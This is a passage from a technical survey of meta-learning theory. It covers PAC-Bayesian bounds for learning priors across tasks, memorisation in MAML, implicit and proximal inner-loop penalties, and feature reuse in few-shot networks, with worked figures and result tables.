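For d = 1,000 and κ = 0.1, it falls from about 32 at a = 0.1 to 3.3 at a = 1 and 1.05 at a = 10. The number of examples needed for a given bound is proportional to its square, so that number falls by a factor of about 900 over this range. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a new task needs only on the order of ‖w*‖²/ε examples if Reptile has seen enough tasks, but their bound on a grows only as T^(1/6). They also assume that Reptile can train on each task's exact expected loss.

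Setting A to the identity and w to ±w* also solves every training task perfectly, but leaves a new task as hard as before. Because these weights minimise the training loss too, ruling them out requires a proof that takes the path of training into account.

Saunshi and colleagues argue that few-shot benchmarks resemble this example more than they resemble a single cluster. In many benchmarks, the classes are numbered randomly in every task. With five classes, this means that no fixed weights can have an average cross-entropy loss below ln 5, or about 1.61. If the tasks are nearly solvable, ρRV must be at least about that large, and the bound ρRV/√n is at least about 0.72 with one example per class. A better proof cannot remove this term, because they also construct convex tasks on which every algorithm has an excess risk of at least order ρRV · min(1/√n, 1/√d). Any real improvement therefore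 requires a different assumption about how tasks are related.

One such assumption is that the tasks share a subspace, which algorithms can also estimate directly. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed to do this when many linear regression tasks share a low-dimensional representation. According to *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025), most such results hold only for linear regression or for losses with bounded gradients, while its framework extends beyond these cases and allows the tasks' best weights to be far apart. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) notes that work on overparametrised linear models has begun to explain why large networks can also adapt from a few examples.

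## Learning a prior over weights from many tasks

A learned starting point is a single vector. PAC-Bayes theory replaces it with a distribution over weights, the prior P, which can also represent how much each weight varies from task to task. With only one task, we have to choose P without looking at the data, for instance by centring it at zero or at the random initial weights. A prior learned from earlier tasks is a better choice, and the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound still holds because this prior does not depend on the new task's sample.

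*Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) applies this argument to a language model that adapts to new users. Training on earlier data fixes the prior P, and the n examples are independent interactions with the new user.

For Gaussians with the same variance σ², the divergence is now a scaled squared distance from a learned centre. For example, a task's weights might lie 10 from zero but only 1 from the learned centre. With σ = 1, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term in the standard bound is then 0.53 for a prior centred at zero and 0.18 for one centred at the learned centre.

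This bound applies to one task after training on it, and gives no reason to expect that the next task's weights will also lie near the centre. Whether they do depends on how many tasks the centre was learned from, and proving it requires a theorem about generalisation across tasks as well as across examples.

### One cost for each task and one for the prior

Pentina and Lampert (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, proved a generalisation bound for learning a prior from many tasks by treating the prior as random. Before seeing any task, the learner fixes a hyperprior, which is a distribution over priors. After seeing T tasks, it replaces the hyperprior with a hyperposterior. For a new task, it draws a prior P from the hyperposterior and trains on the task's sample to get a posterior Q.

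Let D₀ be the divergence of the hyperposterior from the hyperprior, and D_t the average divergence of task t's trained distribution from a prior drawn from the hyperposterior. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

transfer risk ≤ average training error + (1/√T + 1/(T√n)) D₀ + (1/(T√n)) Σ_t D_t + C,

where C = (1/8 + ln(2/δ))/√T + (1/8 + ln(2/δ)/T)/√n.

The proof has two steps, linked by the average expected error on the T observed tasks. The first step goes from training error to this average by pooling all nT examples, which gives the factor 1/(T√n). The second goes from this average to error on new tasks by treating each task together with its sample as one random example. There are T of these, which gives the factor 1/√T.

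The term for choosing the prior, D₀/√T, vanishes as the number of tasks T grows, but the average of the D_t, divided by √n, remains if each task has few examples. Unlimited examples per task would remove only this second term, so they can't make up for having seen too few tasks.

For linear predictors, Pentina and Lampert use Gaussian priors of variance 1 and train each task by ridge regression around the prior's mean. If the hyperposterior has mean h and variance 1, and the hyperprior has mean zero and variance s, the parts of the bound that involve h directly are

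(1/√T + 1/(T√n)) ‖h‖²/(2s) + (1/(2T√n)) Σ_t ‖w_t − h‖²,

where w_t is task t's solution when the centre is h. The sum is biased regularisation again. The other term penalises the centre for being far from zero. In the convex theory of Denevi and colleagues, the cost of finding the centre grew with the centre's norm, whereas here it grows with the square of the norm.

Experiments published in 2014 tested the method on detecting landmines in 29 regions, predicting exam results in 139 London schools and distinguishing collies from 49 other kinds of animal. With s = 1, the centre moved far enough from zero only after many tasks. With s = 10, the method matched or slightly beat ridge regression centred on the average of the earlier tasks' weights. The theorem therefore mainly justified using the simple average, and improved on it little if at all.

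### Training deep networks on the bound

Everything in this bound except the transfer risk is observable, so a learner can minimise it. Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, did this for deep networks, after changing the bound. They applied McAllester's single-task theorem to each task separately and combined the results with a union bound:

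transfer risk ≤ average training error + (1/T) Σ_t √( (D₀ + D_t + ln(2nT/δ)) / (2(n−1)) ) + √( (D₀ + ln(2T/δ)) / (2(T−1)) ).

The newer bound puts the divergences inside square roots, which helps when they are large, as they are for networks. With D₀ and every D_t equal to 1,000, and with 10,000 tasks of 10,000 examples each, the complexity terms add up to about 20 in the older bound and 0.54 in the newer one. When the divergences are small, the older bound can have the smaller terms. The newer bound also has a weakness that the older one lacks, because D₀ appears in every task's term and so part of the penalty for choosing the prior remains even with infinitely many tasks.

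The prior has a learned mean μ_k and variance σ_k² for each weight k, and each task has its own means and variances μ_{t,k} and σ_{t,k}². The divergence for task t is

½ Σ_k [ (μ_{t,k} − μ_k)²/σ_k² + σ_{t,k}²/σ_k² − 1 − ln(σ_{t,k}²/σ_k²) ].

The penalty divides each weight's squared displacement by that weight's learned prior variance. If a weight hardly differs between the training tasks, its prior variance becomes small, so moving it on a new task adds a large penalty. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the prior and every task's distribution over weights together. On a new task the prior stays fixed, and the learner minimises a single-task bound.

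In 2018, Amit and Meir tested the method on variants of MNIST. They created each task by either shuffling the ten labels or making 200 pixel swaps. They trained on five shuffled-label tasks or ten swapped-pixel tasks, each with 60,000 examples. New tasks had 2,000 examples each. The table shows average test error on 20 new tasks.

| Method | Shuffled labels | Swapped pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the new task alone | 2.82% | 7.65% |
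| Starting from one earlier task's weights | 1.07% | 7.95% |
| Prior centred on the average of separately trained weights | 2.72% | 7.63% |
| MAML | 1.16% | 3.77% |
| Learned prior, older bound | 82.8% | 74.9% |
| Learned prior, bound with square roots | 0.91% | 3.40% |
| Learned prior, hierarchical Bayesian objective | 0.85% | 3.52% |

The older bound fails as a training objective because its divergence terms outweigh the training error. Averaging weights, which worked for linear models, is no better here than learning each task alone. The objective in the last row comes from Bayesian statistics rather than a generalisation bound, yet it does about as well as the new bound. The experiment is therefore good evidence for learning a prior, but weaker evidence that the prior has to come from a generalisation bound.

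The learned variances made sense. They were small in the lower layers and large in the output layer for tasks with shuffled labels, and the reverse for tasks with swapped pixels. But a prior learned from only one or two shuffled-label tasks did worse than no prior.

With five tasks and δ = 0.05, the last term of the bound is 0.81 even if D₀ is zero, and it exceeds 1 once D₀ is above about 2.7, so the method's success does not mean that the bound was informative.

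### A closed form for the hyperposterior

Amit and Meir's method stores a separate distribution over weights for every training task, so its memory use grows with T. Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *PACOH*, removed these distributions from the calculation. For any fixed λ, β > 0, their version of the two-level bound contains

average training error + (1/(Tβ)) Σ_t D_t + (1/λ + 1/(Tβ)) D₀.

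For a given prior P, the best trained distribution for task t has density proportional to P(w) exp(−βL̂_t(w)). Let

Z_t(P) = E_{w∼P} exp(−βL̂_t(w)),

the constant that normalises this density. Substituting the density into the divergence gives −β times the training error, minus ln Z_t(P). The training errors then cancel, and for a given prior P task t contributes just −(1/(Tβ)) ln Z_t(P) to the bound. This depends only on how well weights drawn from the prior fit the task before any training. The best hyperposterior then has a closed form too. Its density at P is proportional to

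hyperprior(P) · ∏_t Z_t(P)^(λ/(λ+Tβ)).

Rothfuss and colleagues call this the PAC-optimal hyperposterior, or PACOH. They approximate it with several priors, which they update by gradient steps that also push the priors apart. Memory use no longer depends on T.

With λ = √T and β = √n, the gap between the bound and the transfer risk closes as T and n grow. With λ = T and β = n, the divergence terms shrink faster, but for a loss between 0 and 1, a constant of 1/4 remains however large T and n become. This constant seriously weakens a guarantee on an error rate, but it doesn't affect training because it doesn't change which hyperposterior is best. Rothfuss and colleagues used λ = T and β = n for one of their two algorithms.

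The 2021 experiments with PACOH used few tasks. On Omniglot, with 30 training tasks, PACOH reached 88.5% accuracy on new tasks, with a reported uncertainty of 9 points. A Bayesian neural network that learned each new task alone reached 79.5%. Two older meta-learning methods did worse than that, with Amit and Meir's method at 70.0% and MAML at 69.3%. On each of five regression problems, one of the two PACOH algorithms had the lowest average error.

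A second comparison isolates the effect of the hyperprior. An existing method maximises the same kind of fit over tasks but lacks the D₀ term, which penalises the prior. With fewer than about 100 tasks, that method did much better on its training tasks than on new ones, while PACOH showed hardly any such difference. The penalty therefore reduced overfitting by the outer loop.

Huang and Michailidis (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, carry the approach to data that are not independent. Each task is a system whose state follows x_{s+1} = A_t x_s + noise, and the learner has to estimate the matrix A_t from one short trajectory. The prior is a Gaussian over matrices with learned mean A₀ and learned covariance V. If M_t is the mean after training, the divergence contains

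½ tr( (M_t − A₀) V⁻¹ (M_t − A₀)ᵀ ),

which is a squared Frobenius distance from the learned centre, rescaled by V. Successive states depend on each other, so Huang and Michailidis replace the usual concentration argument with one for martingales. It does not need independent noise, but it assumes that, given the past, the noise averages zero, has bounded covariance and has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. They use the resulting bound to motivate a training objective, fit plus divergence, and report better predictions from short trajectories on synthetic data and brain scans.

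### When one set of weights solves every task

A meta-learner can also fail because its training tasks are too easy to tell apart. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that has to predict how far an object has turned from its reference position, where each object is a task. With 50 training objects, a large network can recognise each object and memorise its reference position, so it answers correctly without using the task's examples. It fails on a new object because it has never learned to use the examples, which are then the only source of the reference position.

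In MAML, if w₀ already solves every training task, the inner gradients are close to zero and the adapted weights stay close to w₀. The outer loop then has almost no error left from which to learn how to adapt. Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as the case where, given the input and the meta-weights (those the outer loop learns), the prediction carries no information about the task's training data.

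Few-shot benchmarks usually avoid the problem with the random class numbering that Saunshi and colleagues discuss. Random numbering leaves the tasks without a good common centre, but it also means the model has to adapt to each task. It can't be used for problems like the rotating objects, where the labels have a fixed meaning.

Memorisation looks ideal by any measure of distance in the inner loop, because the weights do not move and every D_t can be zero. The warning sign is in D₀, since the prior has to contain the solutions to all the training tasks. The remedy of Yin and colleagues therefore acts on the outer loop. They give each penalised meta-weight a Gaussian distribution with learned mean μ_k and variance σ_k², and add to the outer loss

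β · KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, I) ) = (β/2) Σ_k (μ_k² + σ_k² − 1 − ln σ_k²).

The divergence is an upper bound on the information that these weights contain about the training tasks' labels and data, given the test inputs. A weight adds nothing to the divergence only if it is pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty covers only the weights that the inner loop does not update, which in their MAML networks are the layers nearest the input. The inner loop can change the remaining weights as much as a new task requires.

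A limit on distance in the inner loop, by contrast, discourages adaptation, so it encourages memorisation on tasks that a single network can solve. The two-level bounds contain both kinds of penalty, but a method that controls only the D_t does not protect against memorisation.

The supporting theorem uses the fact that MAML measures each task's error on held-out examples. If n is the number of held-out examples per task, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

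transfer risk ≤ average held-out error + ( 1/√(2(n−1)) + 1/√(2(T−1)) ) · √( KL + ln(T(n+1)/δ) ).

The bound has no D_t because the inner loop has not seen the examples used to measure its error. The theorem does not quite cover the algorithm, because it requires the divergence to include everything the outer loop learns, and the algorithm leaves out the starting values of the weights that adapt. The bound is also weak at this scale. For 50 objects with 15 held-out images each and δ = 0.05, the added term exceeds 1 when the divergence is above about 2.2.

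The measured gains were still large. On 15 new objects, the penalty reduced MAML's mean squared error from 5.39 to 2.26. For a method that summarises the task's examples with a second network instead of taking gradient steps, the penalty reduced the error from 8.48 to 2.89, while ordinary weight decay on all weights reduced it only to 6.86. Yin and colleagues also tested few-shot classification in which each class kept the same label across tasks, which made memorising possible. The table gives their 2019 accuracies for MAML without and with the penalty.

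| Tasks | New tasks, no penalty | New tasks, penalty | Training tasks before adapting, no penalty | Training tasks before adapting, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example | 7.8% | 83.3% | 99.2% | 5.0% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples | 50.7% | 94.1% | 45.1% | 5.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example | 26.3% | 43.6% | 99.4% | 20.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 classes, 5 examples | 41.6% | 53.8% | 21.0% | 20.2% |

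With one example per class, ordinary MAML solved the training tasks almost perfectly before adapting, and was close to chance on new ones. With the penalty, accuracy before adapting fell to chance, as intended. In the last row, MAML was already near chance before adapting, yet the penalty still raised accuracy by 12 points, so some of its benefit must come from something other than preventing complete memorisation. On Mini-ImageNet, accuracy with the penalty was only about 3 points above that of a nearest-neighbour classifier.

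### Guarantees for tasks of different sizes

*More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (2024) lets the outer loop learn a distribution over learning algorithms, because many practical methods do not transfer knowledge as a prior. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, build on this framework and tighten the bounds to "fast" rates, which scale as 1/n instead of 1/√n when the training error is small.

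Fast rates come from bounding kl(q|p), the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities q and p, where q is the training error and p is the expected error. Dziugaite and Roy had used this divergence for a single task. When the training error is zero, kl(0|p) = −ln(1 − p), which is at least p. A limit of 0.01 on the divergence therefore limits the expected error to about 0.01, whereas the square-root form limits it only to about 0.07.

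Earlier proofs of fast rates for several tasks needed equal sample sizes. Zakerinia and Lampert show that if the sizes differ, the usual proof gives a rate that depends on the smallest task. They avoid this by keeping a separate divergence for each task. If task t has n_t examples, training error L̂_t and expected error L_t, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ_t n_t kl(L̂_t | L_t) ≤ D₀ + Σ_t D_t + ln(1/δ) + Σ_t ln(2√n_t).

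A computer then searches for the largest average of the L_t that satisfies this inequality. The average can weight tasks equally or by their number of examples. Zakerinia and Lampert give a separate theorem for the second case.

They computed the bounds for linear classifiers on 953 tasks with 102 to 22,530 training examples each, and for a vision transformer with about 5.5 million weights on tasks made from a few classes of CIFAR10 or CIFAR100. The table gives the guaranteed error, averaged equally over the tasks.

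| Tasks | Square-root bound | New fast-rate bound | Fast rate set by the smallest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 953 linear tasks | 38.8% | 38.0% | 71.0% |
| The same tasks, made artificially easier | 18.7% | 13.6% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR10, 3 classes per task | 30.7% | 27.2% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR100, 10 classes per task | 59.5% | 59.1% | 61.6% |

All of these bounds are non-vacuous, and the transformer bounds are well below the error of random guessing, which is 67% for three equally common classes and 90% for ten. The gain from the fast rate is large only where the training error is small. The training error was 21.4% on the original linear tasks and 1.1% on the easiest version.

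For the linear tasks, D_t is a constant plus half the squared distance from a learned centre. The transformer networks lie in a shared low-dimensional subspace, and their divergences come from the number of bits needed to describe the subspace and each task's position in it, rather than from a distance. As with fine-tuned language models, the useful guarantee for a large network comes from compression.

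These values also apply to new examples from the observed tasks, not to new tasks. Zakerinia and Lampert prove a bound for new tasks but do not compute its value. That bound adds a step in which each task counts as one example. With 953 tasks and δ = 0.05, this step would raise the 38.0% to at least 44%, before adding the divergence for what the outer loop has learned.

### Bounds based on mutual information

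Information-theoretic bounds limit the generalisation gap on average over training sets, instead of with high probability. They use the mutual information between the training data and the learned weights in place of a divergence from a chosen prior. *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (Wen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) compares the rates that different proofs give for T tasks with n examples each. Proofs that treat examples and tasks in separate steps give 1/√T + 1/√n, while proofs that bound the whole gap at once give 1/√(nT). The paper's own fast-rate bound gives 1/(nT) when the training error is zero. For 100 tasks of 25 examples, these rates are 0.3, 0.02 and 0.0004.

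The rates treat the mutual information as constant, which makes the comparison look better than it is. Each task's weights depend on that task's own data, so the total information normally grows in proportion to T. A bound of the form √(information/(nT)) then shrinks only as n grows. This agrees with Pentina and Lampert's result that adding tasks cannot remove the uncertainty within each task.

Mutual information between large weight vectors and data is very hard to estimate, so Wen and colleagues also consider an imaginary experiment with twice as many tasks and twice as many examples, in which coin flips determine which ones the learner sees. Their bounds measure how much information the learner's losses contain about the coin flips. Some of these bounds involve only one-dimensional quantities and can therefore be estimated, and they report values close to the measured generalisation gap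 on synthetic and real data. Evaluating these bounds requires the losses on the tasks and examples the learner did not see, which are enough to measure the gap directly.

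## Distance control in few-shot deep learning

Few-shot methods for deep networks rarely compute a generalisation bound, but most of them keep the adapted weights close to the learned starting point. MAML and Reptile do this simply by stopping early. If the inner loop takes k gradient steps of size η from w₀ and no gradient is longer than G, then

‖w_k − w₀‖ ≤ η(‖g_1‖ + … + ‖g_k‖) ≤ ηkG.

Five steps of size 0.005 move the weights by at most 0.025 times the length of the longest gradient.

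The limit loosens as k grows, and a long inner loop also makes the starting point harder to learn. Near a minimum with curvature a in some direction, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηa, so the end point depends on w₀ only through the factor (1 − ηa)^k. With a = 1 and η = 0.1, this factor is 0.59 after 5 steps and about 0.00003 after 100. By then the outer loop gets almost no information about where to start. Full MAML must also store every inner step to differentiate through it.

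### A penalty instead of a step limit

Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, address both problems with biased regularisation. The inner loop of their method, implicit MAML, looks for the weights w_t that minimise

L̂_t(w) + (λ/2) ‖w − w₀‖².

The penalised loss at w_t is no higher than at w₀, where the penalty is zero. For a loss that is never negative, this gives

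‖w_t − w₀‖ ≤ √( 2L̂_t(w₀)/λ ).

The inequality holds without convexity, for any inner optimiser whose final penalised loss is no higher than its initial one. With a starting loss of 1.61 (the cross-entropy of an even guess among five classes) and λ = 0.5, as in the Mini-ImageNet experiments, the weights can move a distance of at most about 2.5, however many steps the optimiser takes.

To find the outer gradient, start from the condition that the inner gradient is zero at the solution:

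∇L̂_t(w_t) + λ(w_t − w₀) = 0.

If w₀ changes slightly, w_t must change so that this remains true. Write H_t for the Hessian of L̂_t at w_t. Differentiating with respect to w₀ gives

H_t (dw_t/dw₀) + λ(dw_t/dw₀ − I) = 0, so dw_t/dw₀ = (I + H_t/λ)⁻¹.

By the chain rule, task t contributes (I + H_t/λ)⁻¹ ∇L̂′_t(w_t) to the outer gradient, where L̂′_t is again the error on fresh examples. This contribution does not depend on the path from w₀ to w_t.

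Along a direction of curvature a, the inverse matrix multiplies the gradient by λ/(λ + a), which is also the weight of the starting point in the quadratic analysis of L2-SP. This factor is small when a is much larger than λ, so the outer loop hardly adjusts w₀ in directions that a task's own examples largely determine. One-step MAML instead multiplies the gradient by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian at w₀. With λ = 1/η, this is the first-order approximation to the inverse when λ is much larger than the curvature.

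Inverting the matrix is infeasible for a large network. Rajeswaran and colleagues instead solve the linear system approximately by conjugate gradients, which needs only Hessian-vector products, and they found five iterations enough. Their method's memory use does not grow with the number of inner steps, whereas MAML's grew linearly on 20-class Omniglot tasks and filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card at about 16 steps. They also prove that the approximate outer gradient is accurate if the penalised inner loss is strongly convex, which a large enough λ ensures. The theorem is about optimisation and does not bound the error on new tasks.

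Implicit MAML's clear gain over MAML is in memory use, but its 2019 accuracies were close to MAML's. On 20-class Omniglot with one example per class, it reached 96.2% with a second-order inner optimiser and 94.5% with gradient descent, while MAML reached 95.8%. On five-class Mini-ImageNet with one example per class, the second-order version scored 49.3% and MAML 48.7%, with uncertainties of nearly two points.

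### The minibatch proximal method

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, in *Efficient Meta Learning via Minibatch Proximal Update*, use the same inner problem but a different outer one. Instead of the error on fresh examples, their outer loop minimises the penalised training loss itself:

F(w₀) = (1/T) Σ_t min_w [ L̂_t(w) + (λ/2) ‖w − w₀‖² ].

A change in w₀ affects each term directly and also through w_t, but the effect through w_t is zero to first order because w_t minimises that term. The gradient for task t is therefore λ(w₀ − w_t), which contains no Hessian, as in the method of Denevi and colleagues for linear predictors. A gradient step on w₀ is Reptile's outer update applied to penalised solutions. The disadvantage is that the outer loop never evaluates the adapted weights on held-out examples.

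At any stationary point of F, the starting point equals the average of the tasks' adapted weights. For non-convex losses, Zhou and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the starting point and this average, at the best of S outer steps, falls like 1/√S. The proof requires λ to exceed the largest curvature of the training loss, which limits the theorem to fairly small adaptations. For a quadratic loss, the inner loop then covers a fraction a/(a + λ) of the distance to the minimum in a direction with curvature a, which is always less than half.

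For convex, smooth losses they also bound the excess transfer risk. Let V² be the mean squared distance from w₀ to the tasks' best weights, and let G limit the length of the loss gradients. The excess is at most

4G²/(λn) + λV²/2,

which equals 2√2·GV/√n at the best λ. With V = G = 1 and n = 100 this is 0.28. In the same worked example, the single-pass bound of Denevi and colleagues gave 0.47 and the regret argument gave 0.1. All three treat the starting point as already known.

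In the 2019 experiments, the method fitted sine waves from a few points more accurately than the other methods did. With five points, its mean squared error was 0.149, against 0.208 for the next best method. On five-class Mini-ImageNet, it beat Reptile by 0.8 points with one example per class and by 1.4 with five. With 20 classes and five examples per class, the lead was larger, at 34.3% against 29.2%.

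The penalty probably had little effect in the five-class case, where λ was 0.1 and the inner loop took eight steps of size 0.001 with Adam. Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the step size per step, so no weight could move much more than 0.008 from its starting value, and at that distance the penalty's gradient is only 0.0008. The small number of steps probably did more than the penalty to keep the weights near their starting values. In the 20-class tasks λ was 10 and there were 16 steps, so the penalty's gradient could reach about 0.16.

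Under a squared-distance penalty, a task with a distant solution pulls strongly on the starting point. Zhou and colleagues replaced ‖w − w₀‖² with ln(1 + ‖w − w₀‖²), so that a task at distance 10 pulls about a fifth as hard as one at distance 1, instead of ten times as hard. They also added blank images to every training class of Mini-ImageNet, at a rate of 5%, which made some tasks meaningless. MAML's one-shot accuracy fell from 46.2% to 36.8%, while the modified method stayed at about 47%. They did not report results for the squared penalty under the same corruption, so it is unclear how much of the robustness comes from the change of penalty.

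### Pulling the tasks' solutions together

In *Unraveling Meta-Learning*, Goldblum, Reich and colleagues (2020) start from a hypothesis about Reptile: it works because it finds weights that lie close to good solutions for many tasks. If so, encouraging the solutions to cluster should help. Their version of Reptile adapts a batch of tasks in parallel and adds to each task's loss a penalty on

(distance from the task's current weights to the average over the batch)².

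Weight clustering penalises the spread between the weights for different tasks, so all of them could move a long way together without increasing the penalty. It normalises each convolutional filter before measuring distance, because a network with batch normalisation could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking all its weights.

The table compares the methods on five-class Mini-ImageNet. The figures date from 2017 to 2020.

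| Method | What limits the movement | 1 example | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order MAML | Few steps | 48.1% | 63.2% |
| MAML | Few steps | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| Reptile | Few steps | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Implicit MAML, second-order | Penalty on distance from w₀ | 49.3% | not reported |
| Minibatch proximal method | Penalty and few steps | 50.8% | 67.4% |
| Reptile with weight clustering | Penalty on spread and few steps | 51.9% | 68.0% |

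Weight clustering improved on Reptile by about two points in both columns, and penalty strengths up to ten times larger or smaller than the best one also helped. The other differences are harder to interpret because the results come from several papers, each with its own tuning.

### How far meta-learned networks move

Goldblum and colleagues also measured how far networks move from their initialisation when they adapt to 1,000 new tasks. Networks trained with weight clustering moved less than those trained with plain Reptile. The penalty has no effect at that stage, because with a single task the average is just that task's own weights. In this case, a method that shortened the distance also raised accuracy.

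The same paper contains a counterexample. R2-D2 and MetaOptNet are meta-learning methods whose inner loop fits only the last layer, R2-D2 by ridge regression and MetaOptNet by a support vector machine. When Goldblum and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of networks trained with these methods, the weights moved a lot but the loss hardly fell, because the networks lie in wide, flat regions of the loss. They were still good few-shot learners. MetaOptNet reached 62.6% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with one example per class, though with a larger network than those in the table.

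Hendryx, Hein and colleagues (2019) measured the distance in *Meta-Learning Initializations for Image Segmentation*. Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to an object. They trained one network with first-order MAML on 760 kinds of object and another with ordinary training on the same data, then adapted both to 240 new kinds, each time taking five steps of size 0.005 on five images.

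| Starting point | Mean Euclidean distance moved | Overlap with the true region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 0.995 | 25.0% |
| Meta-learned | 0.169 | 79.9% |

The total step length ηk is 0.025 for both networks, so the difference must come from the gradients. By the inequality at the start of this section, the average gradient length must have been at least 40 for the jointly trained network and about 7 for the meta-learned one.

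Hendryx and colleagues conclude that good solutions lie closer to the meta-learned start. That is plausible, but the jointly trained network was still failing after five steps, so 0.995 is not its distance to a solution. That network had also been trained to tell hundreds of classes apart and then had to separate one object from its background, which may account for some of the large gradients. However, its weights moved farther throughout the network, not only at the output.

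Tuning the inner loop after meta-training also shows how much movement is useful. With one example, the best setting found was eight steps with a total length ηk of 0.014. With five examples, it was twelve steps with a total length of 0.083, about six times as long. The theory would suggest this increase, since more examples can support a larger radius. However, the gains from tuning were small (0.6 and 1.5 points), and each setting came from one search.

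On five tasks with up to 400 labelled images each, the meta-learned start beat both a jointly trained and an ImageNet-trained start up to about ten examples. Beyond that, all three performed equally well. In a bound of the form ρRV/√n, the benefit of a smaller V likewise shrinks as n grows.

### A penalty on the outer loop

All the penalties so far act while a network adapts to a task. Shu, Meng and Xu (2021), in *Learning an Explicit Hyper-parameter Prediction Function Conditioned on Tasks*, instead penalise the movement of the weights that all tasks share. In their few-shot classifiers, the outer loop trains a feature extractor and the inner loop fits a simple classifier on top of it. They add to the outer loss

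λ Σ_j ‖W_j − W_j⁰‖_F²,

where W_j⁰ is the value of layer j at the very beginning of meta-training. This is the L2-SP penalty moved up one level.

The motivation is a transfer bound that contains the Frobenius version of the fine-tuning theorem by Gouk and colleagues. The bound divides the feature extractor's complexity by √(nT), because the extractor learns from all nT examples, and divides the complexity of each task's classifier by the square root of that task's sample size. A penalty on the features therefore guards against overfitting to the set of training tasks, as the penalty of Yin and colleagues guards against memorisation.

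Shu and colleagues tested it with three meta-learning methods, two networks and four image datasets, with one and five examples per class. Accuracy rose in 41 of the 48 comparisons, by about half a point on average. The largest gain was 2.8 points and the largest loss 0.9. The reported uncertainty of a single result is about half a point or more, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance, but so many small gains are unlikely to be due to chance alone. When the training tasks came from Mini-ImageNet and the new tasks from CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, the average gain was about one point, mostly from one of the three methods.

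Another change motivated by the same bound did at least as well as the distance penalty in several cases. It replaces the feature extractor's last activation with one that has a limited range, which caps the length of the features. For one method and the smaller network, this raised one-example accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by 5.4 points, compared with 0.5 for the distance penalty. Limiting the feature length R in BR/√n can therefore work better than limiting the radius B.

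### Reused features

A short distance could mean that most of the network does not need to adapt. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu et al. (2019) tested this on MAML. They used standard MAML to train networks with four convolutional layers and a final classification layer, then froze some layers when adapting the networks to new Mini-ImageNet tasks.

| Layers held fixed on the new task | 1 example | 5 examples |
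|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| First two | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| All four convolutional layers | 46.3% | 61.0% |

Accuracy fell by only 0.6 and 2.1 points when every layer but the last was fixed. Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's outputs before and after adaptation, using a similarity score between 0 and 1. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5, a pattern already present early in meta-training. The last layer has to change because the classes are numbered randomly.

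ANIL (almost no inner loop) removes the inner loop for all layers but the last during meta-training as well as at test time. On Mini-ImageNet, it matched MAML with one example per class (46.7% accuracy) and scored 1.6 points lower with five. On 20-class Omniglot, it beat MAML by about two points. Each training step was 1.7 times faster than MAML's.

If the features are fixed, learning a new task is a linear problem with a convex loss, so the theory for linear predictors applies without assumptions about how deep networks behave. The B in BR/√n is the distance the last layer moves, and R is the norm of the feature vectors. On this reading, MAML succeeds mostly because the outer loop finds good features, and the distance moved by the rest of the network explains little of its success.

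The loss of two points with five examples is larger than the spread between training runs, so adapting the features does help somewhat when there are more data. The result also comes from benchmarks whose new tasks resemble the training tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes a later experiment with BOIL, which reverses ANIL by keeping the last layer fixed while the features adapt. BOIL did better than both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks came from a different dataset.

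### When the features have to move

Theory supports the view that fixed features are not always enough. Chua, Lei and Lee proved in 2021 that, for some families of tasks with similar but not identical representations, features trained without regard to later fine-tuning can, in the worst case, give no advantage over learning a new task from scratch. They also proved guarantees for fine-tuning from an initialisation learned by a MAML-like algorithm.

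To illustrate the trade-off, suppose fixed features capture all of a task's weight vector except a part of length 0.5, which differs from task to task and points in a direction the features miss. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in 100 dimensions, the labels have no noise, and the loss is the absolute error. A learner restricted to the fixed features has an expected error of at least 0.5·√(2/π), or 0.40, however many examples it sees. If the weights can instead move from the best predictor that the features allow, the bound ρRV/√n, with R² replaced by its average of 100, is 0.5·√(100/n). That is 1.0 for 25 examples and 0.25 for 400. The bound guarantees an improvement over fixed features only when n is more than about one and a half times the dimension, unless the missing part is known to lie in a few directions. With five images, keeping the features fixed can be the better choice,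 even though moving the weights is better with unlimited data.

*Improving Generalization of Meta-Learning with Inverted Regularization at Inner-Level* (2023) flips the sign of the inner-loop penalty during meta-training, so that it rewards what a normal penalty would discourage, and keeps ordinary regularisation in the outer loop. This improves results on new tasks. The idea is that if adaptation generalises badly during training, the outer loop has to find a starting point good enough to make up for it. Shu and colleagues mention a related theoretical result by Bernacchia (2021), which shows that the best inner step size for overparametrised MAML is negative during meta-training.

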